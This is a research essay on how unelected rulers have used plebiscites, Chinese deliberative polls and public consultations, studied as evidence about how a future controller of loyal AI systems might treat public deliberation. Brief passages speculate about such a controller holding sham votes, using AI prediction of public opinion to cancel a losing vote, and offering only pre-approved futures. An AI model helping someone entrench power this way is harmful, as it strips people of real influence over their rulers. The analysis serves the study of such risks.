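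By October 1988 Chile had an electoral register, the opposition had fifteen minutes of television every night, and its volunteers were counting the votes themselves. About 56 per cent voted against Pinochet. Before the government admitted defeat, the air force commander told reporters that Pinochet had lost. The vote led to a competitive election and the end of the regime.

Pinochet didn't have to take this risk. According to work that Penadés and Velasco cite, he could have held parliamentary elections or made way for another candidate. He apparently expected to win. The Chilean businessman Orlando Sáenz said Pinochet "lived in a world of make-believe". The votes of 1978 and 1980 may have contributed to his confidence, since a ruler who has frightened people into voting yes can easily come to believe the result.

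Uruguay's military rulers lost a plebiscite in November 1980, soon after Pinochet won his. They had drafted a constitution that would have given the armed forces a permanent role in government, and they let opponents argue against it in a televised debate. About 57 per cent of voters rejected it. The generals accepted the result but stayed in power for just over four more years, during which they negotiated their departure.

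In February 2000 about 55 per cent of voters in Zimbabwe rejected a draft constitution from Robert Mugabe's government. It would have allowed him to stand for further terms and let the state take farmland without paying for the land itself. Mugabe accepted the defeat on television. Within weeks his supporters were occupying white-owned farms. In April parliament amended the existing constitution to include a similar land clause, and Mugabe ruled until 2017.

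Defeats like these are rare, partly because a ruler who expects to lose usually doesn't hold the vote. If he misjudges public opinion, he can still restrict the campaign, intimidate voters or change the count. He loses only if he also lacks the will or the ability to falsify the result. In Chile, Pinochet lacked the ability, because the opposition had its own figures and the other commanders would not support him in defying them.

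Velasco Monje regards two famous votes, Chile's in 1988 and Spain's in 1976, as exceptions that have given scholars too favourable a view of plebiscites under dictatorship. In the Spanish referendum, the late dictator's own institutions asked voters to approve a transition to democracy.

### Plebiscites and the five tests

A plebiscite with a foregone result fails the test on the agenda by definition, since the ruler chooses the question. It also fails on consequences, because no realistic outcome would change what he does. It works partly through fear of punishment for dissent. It can easily fail on reasons too, because nobody has to give a reason for voting yes or no.

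This literature does a little better on the test about ends. Whether a country should be a monarchy is partly a question of what its people value, and Cuba's 2022 referendum on family law raised such questions more directly. But most of the votes it covers are about who will hold power and for how long.

The plebiscites that rulers lost come closer to real deliberation. In Chile in 1988 and Uruguay in 1980, opponents argued their case on television, many people voted no, and the rulers then changed their plans. Zimbabwe's vote only partly meets the test on consequences, because the government soon enacted part of what voters had rejected. All three votes fail the test on the agenda, because voters could only accept or reject what the rulers had drafted. The openness that made these votes more like deliberation also made it possible for the rulers to lose, which gives later rulers who study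 them a reason to avoid such openness.

### A ruler with nobody to divide

Most of a plebiscite's benefits to a ruler depend on the ruler having opponents. If no general could stage a coup and no crowd could form, the ruler would have nobody to intimidate.

The evidence on who holds plebiscites supports this. According to the 2022 study, they are more common under military dictators, who usually take power by force, and in regimes that allow some organised competition. Near-unanimous votes are generally absent from the communist states, where control is strongest. *Authoritarian personalism, institutional constraints, and plebiscitary rule* (Penadés and Velasco-Monje, 2024) finds that regimes hold plebiscites repeatedly where a ruler with a great deal of personal power faces a legislature or other constitutional bodies that can still obstruct him. He goes to the voters to get round them,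 which a ruler whom nobody can obstruct does not need to do.

An AI controller with loyal machines for soldiers and officials would be more secure than any of these rulers, and so would have less use for a plebiscite. She might still want one in some circumstances:

- If several people share control of the AI, one of them could use a popular vote against the others, as Pinochet did in 1978.
- She might hold one soon after taking power, while people who could resist her still have some means of doing so. Dictators' plebiscites also tend to come early.
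- Foreign governments might treat her differently if she could point to a vote. Russia held plebiscites in the Ukrainian territories that it occupied before it annexed them in 2022, although few governments accepted the results.
- She might simply enjoy winning, or want to believe that people had chosen her.

None of these reasons would lead her to hold an open vote, except perhaps the wish to believe that people chose her. Pinochet seems to have believed that without an open vote. She would also be less likely to give the public a real choice by accident. Pinochet held the 1988 vote because he had misjudged what Chileans thought of him. If AI systems could predict public opinion accurately, a controller who was going to lose would know in time to cancel the vote.

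## How much real deliberation and influence do authoritarian forums allow?

A plebiscite lets people accept or reject what a ruler has drafted. Some Chinese local governments have given residents much more influence than that. In the best-documented case, the leaders of Zeguo, a township in the city of Wenling in Zhejiang province, let a random sample of residents debate for a day which building projects to fund, and then funded the ones the sample preferred.

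### One day in Zeguo

Officials in the area already consulted people often, holding 1,190 village-level *kentan*, or "sincere heart-to-heart discussions", between 1996 and 2000. Meetings like these, and the public hearings that were spreading through China at the time, tend to attract whoever has the most at stake. The director of one city's price bureau complained that price hearings often ended in increases because businesses dominated them.

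James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed Deliberative Polling to avoid this problem. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to argue, and then survey them again. In November 2004 Baogang He, one of the two scholars behind the idea of authoritarian deliberation, invited Fishkin to explain the method at a workshop in Hangzhou. Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call* reports that Jiang Zhaohua, Zeguo's party secretary, volunteered his town when the question of where to try it came up. Zeguo's experience may therefore not be a good guide to what would happen in towns whose leaders did not volunteer.

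In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*, Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010) describe what happened next. They helped local officials prepare the questionnaires and briefing materials, so their assessment is not independent.

Zeguo's officials had a list of thirty possible projects, including roads, parks, a bridge and sewage works. Together these would have cost about 137 million yuan, but the town could raise only about 40 million, enough for ten to twelve. The leaders promised in advance to fund whichever projects the sample rated highest after the discussion. A committee of experts studied each project, and the briefing materials gave arguments for and against it.

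In March 2005 the organisers drew 275 names from the household register. Of these, 269 answered the first questionnaire, 257 came to the discussion on 9 April, and 235 completed the final questionnaire. Everyone who came received 50 yuan, then worth about six dollars. Each household could choose which member took part, and about two-thirds of the participants were men. Later polls corrected this by sampling individuals from the electoral list. Zeguo also had about as many migrants as permanent residents, roughly 120,000 of each, and the migrants probably had no chance of taking part because migrants in China are usually registered in the place they came from.

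The participants spent the day moving between sixteen small groups and meetings of the whole sample. The groups were led by local high school teachers trained to keep the discussion fair and hide their own opinions. Each group discussed the advantages and disadvantages of the projects, agreed on questions, and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. At the end, everyone filled in the questionnaire again, in confidence. Confidentiality mattered because party officials were running the event, and it also meant that nobody had to defend a vote to their neighbours.

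People did change their minds. They rated each project from 0 to 10, and the average rating changed significantly for twelve of the thirty, compared with about three expected by chance. Support for a sewage works at Danyan rose from 7.5 to 9.1. Support for the second stage of Wenchang Park, a kind of town square meant to improve the town's image, fell from 5.2 to 3.5. These averages cover only the people who rated a project both times, between 81 and 167 of the 235, depending on the project.

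Fishkin and his co-authors also checked for some common failings of group discussion. Educated or wealthy people can dominate, but here the sample moved away from the initial views of the entrepreneurs and merchants on eight of ten categories of project. Discussion can also push groups towards extremes, which happened about as often as chance would predict. Participants also learned something, as the share of correct answers to four factual questions about the town rose from 31 to 42 per cent, though most answers were still wrong.

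The local People's Congress, the town's legislature, overwhelmingly approved the results. The town built all twelve projects that participants rated highest and had built none of the others by the time the study appeared.

### How much did the arguing matter?

The results surprised Jiang, who had not expected high ratings for sewage treatment or low ones for roads and projects to improve the town's image. If he had followed his own idea of what people wanted, he would have built different things.

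But a ruler can correct a mistake like that without any deliberation. The study's average ratings show that ten of the twelve projects ranked highest after the discussion were already in the top twelve in March, before it took place. The discussion replaced two road schemes with a street improvement project and environmental works for some industrial zones. An ordinary survey would therefore have given the town nearly the same list. Zeguo's residents had influence mostly because the leaders promised to be bound by their answers, and relatively little because of the day of discussion.

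The discussion may have changed people's reasons more than it changed the list. Projects that would benefit the whole township gained support and those that would benefit only a few villages lost it, with a correlation of 0.66 between the breadth of a project's benefits and its change in rating. Fishkin and his colleagues see this as a growth in public spirit, but it could also be better-informed self-interest. A farmer who learns that a road serves only another village has a selfish reason to rate it lower, and if farmers from every village do this, the sewage works that serves them all will rise to the top.

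Jiang thought the exercise had strengthened his position. "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back," he said, because people now accepted the choice of projects and the town could carry them out more easily. A nearby town that gave land to chemical plants without consulting the public had protests and riots. This is only one comparison, and people are likely to object more to a chemical plant than to a park.

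### What became of the Wenling polls

Zeguo held a second poll in March 2006. The participants again cared a lot about the environment, and Jiang appointed an environmental official and found about a million more yuan for environmental projects. A nearby factory copied the method to reform working conditions. In 2008 the town put its entire budget up for discussion. Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper, dates the discussion to 20 February and reports that 175 of the 197 people selected took part. Fishkin and his co-authors date it to July and report that 75 of the 97 deputies to the local People's Congress watched, and that the deputies adjusted the budget when they met a week later.

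In 2017 He and Warren wrote that the practice had become institutionalised because it was popular, and that a district of Shanghai had held a similar poll in 2015. Their assessment is now nine years old, and one of them, He, had helped design the first poll. It is unclear how much of Wenling's budget its residents still decide.

### Do officials act on what people tell them?

Few places in China have held anything like the Zeguo poll. Many more people contact the government through online petitions, mayors' mailboxes and comment periods. *From Internet to Social Safety Net* (Jiang, Meng and Zhang, 2019) analysed over 900,000 petitions on one major platform and found that a substantial share concerned the problems of poorer people and came from less developed rural and suburban areas. Online petitions therefore reach people who are unlikely to attend a hearing on prices.

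Researchers have found it easiest to measure whether officials reply. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, ran an online field experiment across 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third of the county governments responded to an ordinary request. They were considerably more likely to respond when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to a higher level of government. Distelhorst and Hou, in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, used more than 1,200 realistic appeals to test the "Mayor's Mailbox", through which people can contact local leaders, and found it about as responsive as similar institutions in democracies. It worked better in places with more modern economies and more intense social conflict. *How Do Online Public Messages Affect Local Government Responsiveness in China?* covers 3,900 messages from thirteen cities between 2011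 and 2017 and describes officials' responses as highly selective.

These results fit the view that consultation depends on pressure. Officials answer because a crowd might gather or a superior might find out if they don't, and a ruler who had neither worry would lack those reasons to answer. A reply is also weak evidence of influence, because an official whose superiors count replies can send one without changing anything.

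Meng, Pan and Yang (2017), in *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, came closer to the question of influence by asking 1,377 provincial and city leaders whether they were willing to take citizens' suggestions into account. Asked directly, most officials would probably claim to be. So Meng and his colleagues used a list experiment, which lets people give an honest answer without revealing it. Suppose, for example, that half the officials see a list of four things that might influence a decision and the other half see the same list with "suggestions from the internet" added. Each official says only how many of the items influence him, not which ones. If the average is 2.1 for the short list and 2.7 for the long one, about 60 per cent of officials must have counted the extra item, though nobody can tell which officials they were. (These numbers are invented.)

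The leaders were about equally receptive to suggestions from the internet and from formal institutions, except when they perceived antagonism between the state and its citizens. They then became less receptive to what people said online, while their receptivity to formal institutions did not change. This is a serious limitation if the purpose of consultation is to discover discontent. When uninvited criticism would be most informative, leaders rely relatively more on formal institutions, where the party has the most control over who speaks. The experiment measured willingness, though, and a willing leader may still lack the money or power to act.

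*Authoritarian responsiveness* (Kornreich 2019) tests whether public comments changed China's health reform by comparing the draft that people commented on with the version that followed. It analyses a random 2 per cent, or about 560, of the 27,899 online comments the government received. Comments did affect the revisions, even after controlling for media coverage and the bureaucracy's existing preferences. The government was more responsive to street-level implementers, the people who would have to carry out the reform, than to other groups. They may have known more about what would go wrong. But they could also do more damage by carrying out the reform badly, which gave the government a reason to keep them content.

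The largest recent consultation can't be tested this way. In May and June 2025 the party invited online suggestions for China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, and state media reported more than three million. The party collected them before publishing any draft, so outsiders have no earlier version to check whether a suggestion that appears in the final plan was already there.

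The strongest evidence that ordinary people can change what officials do concerns pollution. In a national field experiment, *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability*, researchers varied how they sent appeals about firms that were breaking pollution standards. When they appealed to the regulator publicly on social media, the firm's later violations fell by 60 per cent. The researchers assigned the method at random, so the appeals very probably caused the drop. But the researchers were asking the state to enforce standards it had already set, not debating what those standards should be.

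### Advice from invited guests

China also has a large system of purely advisory bodies, the People's Political Consultative Conferences, which exist at every level of government from the county upwards. Around 60 per cent of their delegates are not party members, and they include business owners, academics and doctors, but the party screens every candidate for political loyalty. Delegates may propose almost anything, from repairing a particular street to reforming a province's social security system, and the responsible department must reply within five months.

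Hainan province published those replies, and *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* (Wiebrecht 2024) uses them to examine 9,589 suggestions that delegates made between 2005 and 2019. Coders sorted the replies into five categories, ranging from outright refusals to replies saying that the department had already carried out the suggestion or explaining when and how it would. The government refused one delegate who wanted it to regulate teacher training in private schools. Another delegate had asked for traffic lights at a junction, and the city had installed them.

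Most replies fell just below the top category. They supported the suggestion and promised to "strengthen" or "explore" something, but gave no plan for doing it. Far fewer committed the government to an action that anyone could check.

Wiebrecht also estimated that delegates who cited statistics had about 25 per cent higher odds of getting a firm commitment in response to their suggestions, though the effect was smaller and less certain once he accounted for who the delegate was. Delegates who cited existing laws also did better. Party members, government officials and delegates who quoted Xi Jinping had no general advantage, but members of the conference's own leadership had about 50 per cent higher odds of a firm commitment than ordinary delegates.

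This is moderately good evidence that some departments read the proposals and reward useful ones. It fits badly with the idea that the conference only repeats official views. The preference for expertise appeared only after 2012, when political controls were tightening. Grievances that might lead to collective action made little difference here, unlike the threats of protest that Chen and her co-authors studied. One explanation is that delegates are invited guests, and nobody expects them to protest.

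The result has limitations. Wiebrecht measured what departments promised, and he notes that he cannot tell whether a delegate changed officials' minds or suggested something they already wanted to do. Hainan was also the only province to publish its replies, and nobody outside knows why, though its officials may have been unusually proud of them.

The differences between departments suggest what kind of advice officials want. Departments dealing with water, agriculture and the environment were more open to suggestions backed by evidence, while the public security bureau was less open regardless of who wrote or what evidence they cited. A delegate who supports a proposal by citing existing laws has usually accepted the aims of those laws. In *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, Kornreich found that Chinese officials now routinely consult experts when they draft major policies,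 but that not all of these consultations involve high-quality deliberation.

In the Wilson Center's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi's "Responsive Government" Reforms on Policy Deliberation*, political scientist Jessica Teets contrasts earlier consultation, which relied on community-based channels, with Xi's reforms, which gather information from unconnected individuals. Li describes the same separation in China's complaint channels. This separation leaves people little chance to argue with each other about which problems matter most.

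### What people may discuss

According to He and Warren, China's Communist Party decides which issues people may deliberate about, how far the discussion may range and at which level of government it takes place. Most forums are local. They deal with municipal services and economic performance and pass demands to representatives the party controls. Leaders try to keep discussions from spreading to places and subjects they have not approved. Under Xi, the party has forbidden discussion of "constitutional" or "liberal" democracy.

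Within these limits the subjects have become more serious. In 2005 a typical forum discussed tourism or cultural signs. When He suggested to a workshop in Beijing that year that citizens' juries could deal with petitions, officials dismissed the idea as too idealistic because they saw petitions as almost a national security matter. A decade later several local governments were using juries for petitions, and people were arguing in public about land seizures, demolitions and compensation.

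Some local governments have also given up some control over the agenda. In 2013 Yanjin County in Yunnan began letting randomly selected citizens and elected representatives make new proposals for its budget, and decided the matter by majority vote. In Haining, Zhejiang, petitioners choose their jurors from a pool of a hundred. Since 2014 the organisers have had to announce the jurors' votes immediately, which leaves officials no time to adjust them.

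The case closest to a question about values comes from Huizhou, in Guangdong. Women who had married outside their villages petitioned for an equal share of village wealth, and the city used a modified Deliberative Poll to settle the dispute. The dispute raised questions about justice and membership as well as money, such as whether a woman who marries an outsider still belongs to her village and whether she should count equally with her brothers. He and Warren call the poll a success, but they are describing the more impressive experiments and don't estimate what share of Chinese forums are like these.

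### Is it deliberation at all?

The Chinese term for what the party promotes is *xieshang minzhu*. *Xie* suggests doing things together and *shang* suggests talk or consultation, so translators may choose either "consultative democracy" or "deliberative democracy", though He and Warren prefer "deliberative". The party's 2015 directives describe the practice both as a resource for the legitimacy of its leadership and as a way to make the people "masters".

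Critics think this reading of authoritarian forums is too generous. In *When Trees Fall, Monkeys Scatter* (2017), the political theorist John Keane calls China a "phantom democracy", meaning roughly that its rulers use democratic-looking institutions to win consent without letting anyone remove them. Garry Rodan's *Participation Without Democracy* (2018), a book about Southeast Asia, treats new channels of participation as a means of containing conflict. Whoever designs a channel decides which conflicts people can raise through it. In *Deliberative democratization* (2015), Ian O'Flynn and Nicole Curato propose assessing the whole political system instead of individual forums. By that standard, a successful forum in Zeguo counts for little if newspapers, universities and courts cannot continue the discussion.

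In *Authoritarian deliberation revisited*, He and Wagenaar (2018) concede much of this. They describe the process as highly controlled, as a precarious balance between legal rule and state intervention, and as "mutual instrumentalism", presumably because officials and citizens each use it for their own purposes. But they maintain that local participants still find room for democratic expression, and that local experiments can develop elements of deliberative democracy. They add that the concept applies outside China, since deliberation in authoritarian and liberal democratic systems is becoming more alike in process and outcome.

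The last point does not help their case much, since consultations in democracies that have come to resemble Chinese ones may simply be poor. A more awkward problem is that He and Wagenaar say a "soft coercion" accompanies much authoritarian deliberation, while He and Warren's definition excludes any influence that depends on threats or coercion. So to the extent that people in a forum agree because they feel pressured, even politely, they aren't deliberating by He's own standard.

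Keane and Rodan care mostly about who holds power, though, and He and Warren never claimed that the party had given up power at the top. Both sides could accept that Zeguo's residents exchanged reasons for a day and that the town then built their sewage works. They disagree about how much that matters in a country where residents can't discuss who should govern it, and a single forum can't settle that disagreement.

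### How the forums do on the five tests

The table applies the five tests of real value deliberation to three of the cases.

| Test | Zeguo poll, 2005 | Online comments and petitions | Hainan's consultative conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question concerns ends | Slightly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Participants can add to the agenda | No | Yes for petitions, little for comments on drafts | Yes, within political limits |
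| Nobody punishes dissent | Yes, on the choice of projects | Uncertain | Doubtful, as the party screens delegates for loyalty |
| People exchange reasons that can change minds | Yes | Mostly not | Partly, in writing |
| The result can change what rulers do | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Zeguo does best. It passes the tests on reasons and consequences, which are the hardest for plebiscites to pass. It also gets a little credit on ends, because choosing between clean water and a handsome town square is partly about what people value. None of the three cases had a question mainly about ends. Huizhou's poll on married women comes closer, and Yanjin's budget meetings opened the agenda, but these were separate forums in different provinces.

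Whether participants can dissent safely is the hardest test to judge from outside. People in Zeguo could safely prefer a sewage works to a park because no powerful person had much to lose, but this does not show whether they could have safely objected to the party secretary. Researchers mostly have no forums on politically sensitive subjects to study.

Zeguo's closed agenda may also explain why its leaders were willing to bind themselves to the result. Officials had designed all thirty projects, so they could accept any outcome. The promise would have been much riskier if residents had been free to propose cutting officials' salaries or closing a polluting factory that paid most of the town's taxes. AI controllers could make a similar offer about the long-term future by drawing up thirty futures they already found acceptable, letting a random sample of humanity argue sincerely about them,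 and carrying out the winner as promised.

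## Have unelected rulers asked their people about values?

In most of the Chinese forums that researchers have studied, people discuss how to reach goals that officials have already set. Unelected rulers have occasionally invited discussion of questions closer to those a long reflection would address, such as whether to allow abortion, who may marry and who should govern.

The cases below come from the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Bhutan. They were chosen for their relevance, so they can't be used to estimate how often rulers hold such consultations or how often the public gets its way. Communist parties ran four of the five countries, so the cases leave out most kinds of dictatorship.

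Few consultations are purely about ends or purely about means. A government may want help with a policy whose purpose it has already decided, and people may respond by disputing the purpose.

### Abortion, marriage and national feelings

In 1920 Soviet Russia became the first state to legalise abortion. By the mid-1930s famine and the forced collectivisation of farms had caused a demographic disaster, and Stalin's government wanted more births. According to Siegelbaum's *Abolition of Legal Abortion*, public discussion of a ban began on 26 May 1936, when Soviet newspapers printed a draft law and asked for comments.

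*On the history of the ban on abortion in the USSR* (Pivovarov and Shok, 2019) compares the public's letters with Stalin's handwritten notes on the drafts. None of the leaders who worked on the bill wrote anything about women's rights. They argued mainly about the cost of nurseries, maternity beds and benefits, so for them the ban was a means to a larger population. Many letter-writers treated it as a question of ends. One of them, Margit Reich, wrote that childbearing was "a right, not a compulsory obligation of women". Others raised practical objections. A medical student wrote to the newspaper *Izvestiia* that the ban was premature because young couples had nowhere to live with a baby (*Abolition of Legal Abortion*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

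*Pravda*, the party's newspaper, received almost 9,000 letters in three weeks. Only 593 supported a total ban on abortion and 589 opposed any ban, while most of the rest wanted a general ban with exceptions. Two ministers had proposed something similar during the drafting. They wanted local commissions to permit an abortion when a woman couldn't care for a child for social, domestic or work reasons. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha. Wrong" in the margin.

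On 3 June, eight days after the discussion began, the party's head of press proposed ending it. The newspapers were supposed to be discussing a new constitution, but readers were far more interested in abortion. The government then outlawed abortion, and anyone who performed one faced at least two years in prison, according to *Family Laws of 1936*. In the final decree, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Protection of Motherhood*, the government claimed to be responding to "numerous statements made by toiling women" and to have considered citizens' comments. Stalin had crossed out a similar claim about women's initiative in an early draft.

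The government lifted the ban in 1955. Randall explains in *Repealing the Ban on Abortion* that officials still wanted more births but had come to believe that illegal abortions damaged women's fertility more than legal ones. The new decree also recognised a woman's right to control her reproduction, which Reich had argued for in 1936.

Cuba's leaders gave way to public objections, at least for a time. In July 2018 the National Assembly approved a draft constitution whose Article 68 defined marriage as a union between two people, without specifying their sex. VOA reports that a daughter of Raúl Castro, the Communist Party's leader, had promoted the change. From August to November, Cubans discussed the draft at 133,681 meetings. Cuba Solidarity Campaign's *Constitutional update concludes* gives the official attendance figure as 8.9 million, in a country of just over 11 million. Some people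 may have been counted twice, since they could attend one meeting at work and another near home.

Marriage came up at two-thirds of the meetings. OnCuba News' *Article on egalitarian marriage in draft of Cuban constitution modified* reports that officials recorded 192,408 opinions on it, of which 158,376 (82 per cent) favoured keeping marriage between a man and a woman. People chose whether to speak, so this doesn't show that 82 per cent of Cubans agreed. Evangelical churches were also threatening to defeat the entire constitution in the referendum the government planned for February 2019. The drafters removed the definition of marriage and left the matter to a future Family Code, though officials insisted that this was not a retreat.

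In 2022 the government returned with a Family Code that allowed same-sex marriage. It held another round of public meetings and then a referendum, in which about two-thirds of voters approved the code. The opponents of 2018 had delayed the change by four years. Some Cubans may have changed their minds since 2018, but it is difficult to know how many, because a secret ballot also counts people who keep quiet at meetings and the government had campaigned hard for a yes.

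China's legislature dropped an unpopular clause in similar circumstances. In September 2023 it invited comments on a revised public security law that would have punished dress or speech harmful to the "spirit" or "feelings" of the Chinese nation. The maximum penalties would have been 15 days' detention or a fine of 5,000 yuan (about 680 dollars), according to China Media Project. Legal experts warned that the police could interpret the wording however they liked. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) reports that about 100,000 people submitted more than 120,000 comments within a month. The median Chinese consultation of this kind attracts 322 people.

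The legislature's second draft, released in June 2024, dropped the clause. Shen Chunyao, a member of the legislature's law committee, called the wording subjective and open to misinterpretation, according to Liang's *China drops controversial ‘hurt feelings’ clause from public security admin law*. But Caixin's *Draft Law Drops Clause That Bans ‘Hurting the Spirit and Feelings of the Chinese Nation’* (2024) points out that the new draft explicitly banned similar acts. The legislature adopted the law in June 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The law penalises people who wear clothes or symbols in public that glorify wars of aggression, if they refuse to stop and cause what the authorities consider a bad social effect.

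The public seems to have had real influence on the wording. But the objection that the wording was vague concerned only the means. The state could accept that objection and still pursue its aim of punishing people for offending the nation. A debate about values would have examined that aim.

Fisman and his co-authors used the comment period to study why people do or don't object. They showed about 2,000 people short videos for or against the clause, then offered to pass on their comments to the government anonymously. Among people who saw no video, 11.4 per cent wrote a critical comment. The nationalist videos lowered this share by 4.8 percentage points, and the critical ones raised it by 6.6. Fear of the government did not seem to explain the results, because in a separate list experiment with 312 people, they found no significant concern that the authorities would target critics.

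The researchers think participants' beliefs about each other mattered more. Participants overestimated how unpatriotic others would consider a critic. When the researchers told another group of about 500 people what earlier participants really thought, an emotional nationalist video had no more effect on comments than a calm one. This supports their explanation, though a comparison with people who had watched no video would have been stronger evidence. If they are right, a ruler who controls what people watch can change the result of a consultation without threatening anybody.

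### The party's right to rule

The Soviet public discussed the draft constitution, which had displaced abortion from the newspapers, on a much larger scale. Between June and December 1936, an estimated 42 million people attended meetings about it and made more than 43,000 suggestions. In *Stalin's Constitution*, Lomb (2018) studied the discussion in the Kirov region, north-east of Moscow, and concluded that it led to no substantive changes. The leaders mainly wanted to mobilise people to help build the state. They had already settled the official doctrine. In the speech reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Stalin on the Draft Constitution*, Stalin called socialist ownership the "unshakable foundation" of Soviet society.

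The people of Kirov mostly asked for practical things, but they often justified them by appealing to fairness. Collective farmers asked why, if all citizens were equal, the draft promised holidays to workers but not to them. Some other proposals would have reduced people's liberties. Of 244 suggestions about the article on voting rights, 203 would have restricted the clergy or people who had previously lost the vote, such as former kulaks (prosperous peasants). Stalin kept universal suffrage anyway. Of 223 suggestions about an article that required a court's or prosecutor's approval for arrests, 198 would have let the police or other citizens make arrests without it. Crime was common in the countryside, and the police were far away.

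Central officials did read what people said, partly to look for enemies. In August they ordered the regions to report any anti-Soviet behaviour in the discussion. Officials in Kirov reported a farmer's complaint that peasants worked like slaves, and a woman's remark that the state was closing churches although most people opposed it. They also classed a proposal for collective farmers' trade unions as anti-Soviet. The same few incidents appear in several reports, so open dissent was probably rare. Lomb argues that reports like these helped cause the mass repression of 1937, along with an economic crisis, foreign threats and many other factors. What people said at the meetings added to the leaders' fears, but this does not establish that the speakers were among the victims.

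The discussion did have consequences for local officials. Stalin wanted ordinary people to expose incompetent ones, and villagers in the Kirov region used it to remove local council members, in one case for "systematic drunkenness". China's central leaders now use public complaints for much the same purpose.

In China's Hundred Flowers campaign the punishment was much more direct. In 1956 and 1957 the party encouraged intellectuals to criticise it, under the slogan "Let a hundred flowers bloom, let a hundred schools of thought contend". It gave them no draft to comment on and at first set no clear limit on the subject. After hesitating, many people spoke up. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Silence that Preceded China’s Great Leap into Famine* describes calls for the party to give up power and a "Democratic Wall" at Beijing University where posters attacked Mao Zedong himself.

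Mao encouraged criticism in a speech in February 1957. By the time the party published the speech in June, people had already spoken out. According to Jenne's *People ask for criticism, but they only want praise*, the published version added the condition that an idea could count as correct only if it strengthened socialism and helped to consolidate party control. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign that followed, hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs or their freedom, and some killed themselves. Wikipedia's *Anti-Rightist Campaign* gives the official count of people labelled "rightists" as 552,877, which includes victims of personal grudges who may never have criticised the party. Chu Anping, an editor who had accused the party of treating the whole country as its own, disappeared, according to the 8964 Museum.

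Mao later said that the campaign had "enticed the snakes out of their lairs", as if he had planned a trap, but he may have been disguising a mistake. Chong (2019) describes leaders who had wanted new ideas and changed course when the criticism turned into attacks on the party. A person deciding whether to speak can't easily tell a trap from a sincere invitation that the ruler will regret, and in 1957 the penalty was the same either way. Radio Free Asia's *Fifty Years On, Deaths, Persecution of Anti-Rightist Era Still Taboo in China* (2007) reported that the subject was still taboo.

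Vietnam's Communist Party heard the same demand in 2013 and mostly ignored it. That January, the government asked for comments on a revised constitution. Bảo Khánh (2025), in *An Incomplete Social Contract*, recalls loudspeakers broadcasting continuously and vehicles taking feedback forms to homes. Human Rights Watch's *Vietnam* reports that hundreds of thousands of people responded and that many called for an end to one-party rule. The chairman of the National Assembly claimed 20 million comments by late March, according to Hoang, Huynh and Nguyen (2013), writing for an opposition party. His figure probably includes the household forms.

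Some of the best-known criticism came in Petition 72, named after the 72 intellectuals who first signed it. ASAA's *Vietnam moves cautiously on constitutional reform* (2015) lists its demands, which included an army that answers to the people instead of the party, private ownership of land, unconditional human rights, and a referendum on the constitution. The signatories also asked the government to extend the consultation until the end of the year, but it granted a shorter extension. A newspaper dismissed its journalist Nguyễn Đắc Kiên after he publicly criticised the party leader for condemning people who made such demands.

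Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the constitution on 28 November 2013. A key public demand had been to abolish the article that protects the Communist Party's power. *Communist Party Maintains Firm Grip in Vietnam's Charter Change* reports that the constitution instead reaffirmed the party as the "leading force of the state and society".

Vietnam consulted the public on its constitution again in 2025. *More than 280 million public opinions on amendments to 2013 Constitution*, from the party's newspaper, Nhan Dan, gives the total as 280,226,909 comments, in a country of about 100 million people. Nhan Dan credits the state's identity app with making it easier to take part, though the app presumably also made it easier to identify who had objected.

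### A king who wanted less power

Bhutan best supports the idea that a secure ruler may open fundamental questions to the public. In 2001, its fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, ordered officials to begin work on the country's first written constitution. The draft would turn Bhutan into a parliamentary democracy and reduce his powers. Nepali Times' *Surprise and suspicion greet King Jigme* found no domestic movement for democracy and no discernible pressure from abroad.

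Sonam Kinga, who sat in the parliament that later debated the draft, describes the king's process in *The Constitution*. A committee of 39, including one member elected by each of the twenty districts, prepared the text. In March 2005 the government put the draft on a website and sent a copy to every household. The king began public meetings in the capital that October, and his son, the crown prince, continued them around the country until May 2006.

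At every meeting people worried that democracy was coming too soon. People in Dagana, a southern district, feared that political parties would neglect the large rural population, according to RAOnline (2006), a website about Bhutan. The king replied that monarchy was weak because everything depended on one person, whose good intentions could change. He argued that democracies had failed elsewhere because people in power abused them, and that the safest time to introduce one was when the country was peaceful and prosperous. When people from small districts feared that larger ones would outvote them, the crown prince had individual clauses read aloud and explained to them.

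So the discussion had many of the features of real deliberation about values, and its subject was who should hold power. The king had also said a referendum would decide the matter, but he never held one. According to Kinga, the worry was that voters would reject the constitution, and therefore democracy, and that the old National Assembly would reject it too. Officials later treated the district meetings as a kind of referendum, although people at those meetings had said they were not ready.

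Bhutan held parliamentary elections in 2008, and the new parliament then spent three weeks on the draft constitution. Some members thought it wrong to alter a gift from the king, although he had asked people not to regard it as a gift. They debated nearly fifty articles and sections and changed a few. The most notable addition banned capital punishment, which the fourth king had already abolished by decree. The crown prince, who had since become king, signed the constitution that July and said it belonged to the people.

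Bhutan supports the first step of the argument about AI controllers better than any other case. Its ruler, whom nobody was threatening, consulted his people on a fundamental question. Legitimacy was apparently one of his motives, because he wanted the constitution to rest on the people's authority instead of his own. His security may also have helped, because he could invite objections to his plan without fearing that they would bring him down.

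It is much weaker evidence that such a ruler would let public reflection decide anything. The king had settled on democracy before the first meeting. He listened, argued back and went ahead, and when he seemed likely to lose a vote, he proceeded without one. His decision is more admirable because he was giving power away, but that didn't increase the public's influence over the decision. A ruler with worse aims could follow the same procedure.

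The case is also limited evidence about whether people could disagree with the king safely, because they did so by asking him to stay in charge, which is about the safest way to contradict a monarch. About 100,000 Bhutanese refugees had more serious complaints, but they were outside the country and took no part. They described the reform as an attempt to distract the world from their situation. The government recognised only 534,000 people as citizens, so there was nearly one refugee for every five citizens.

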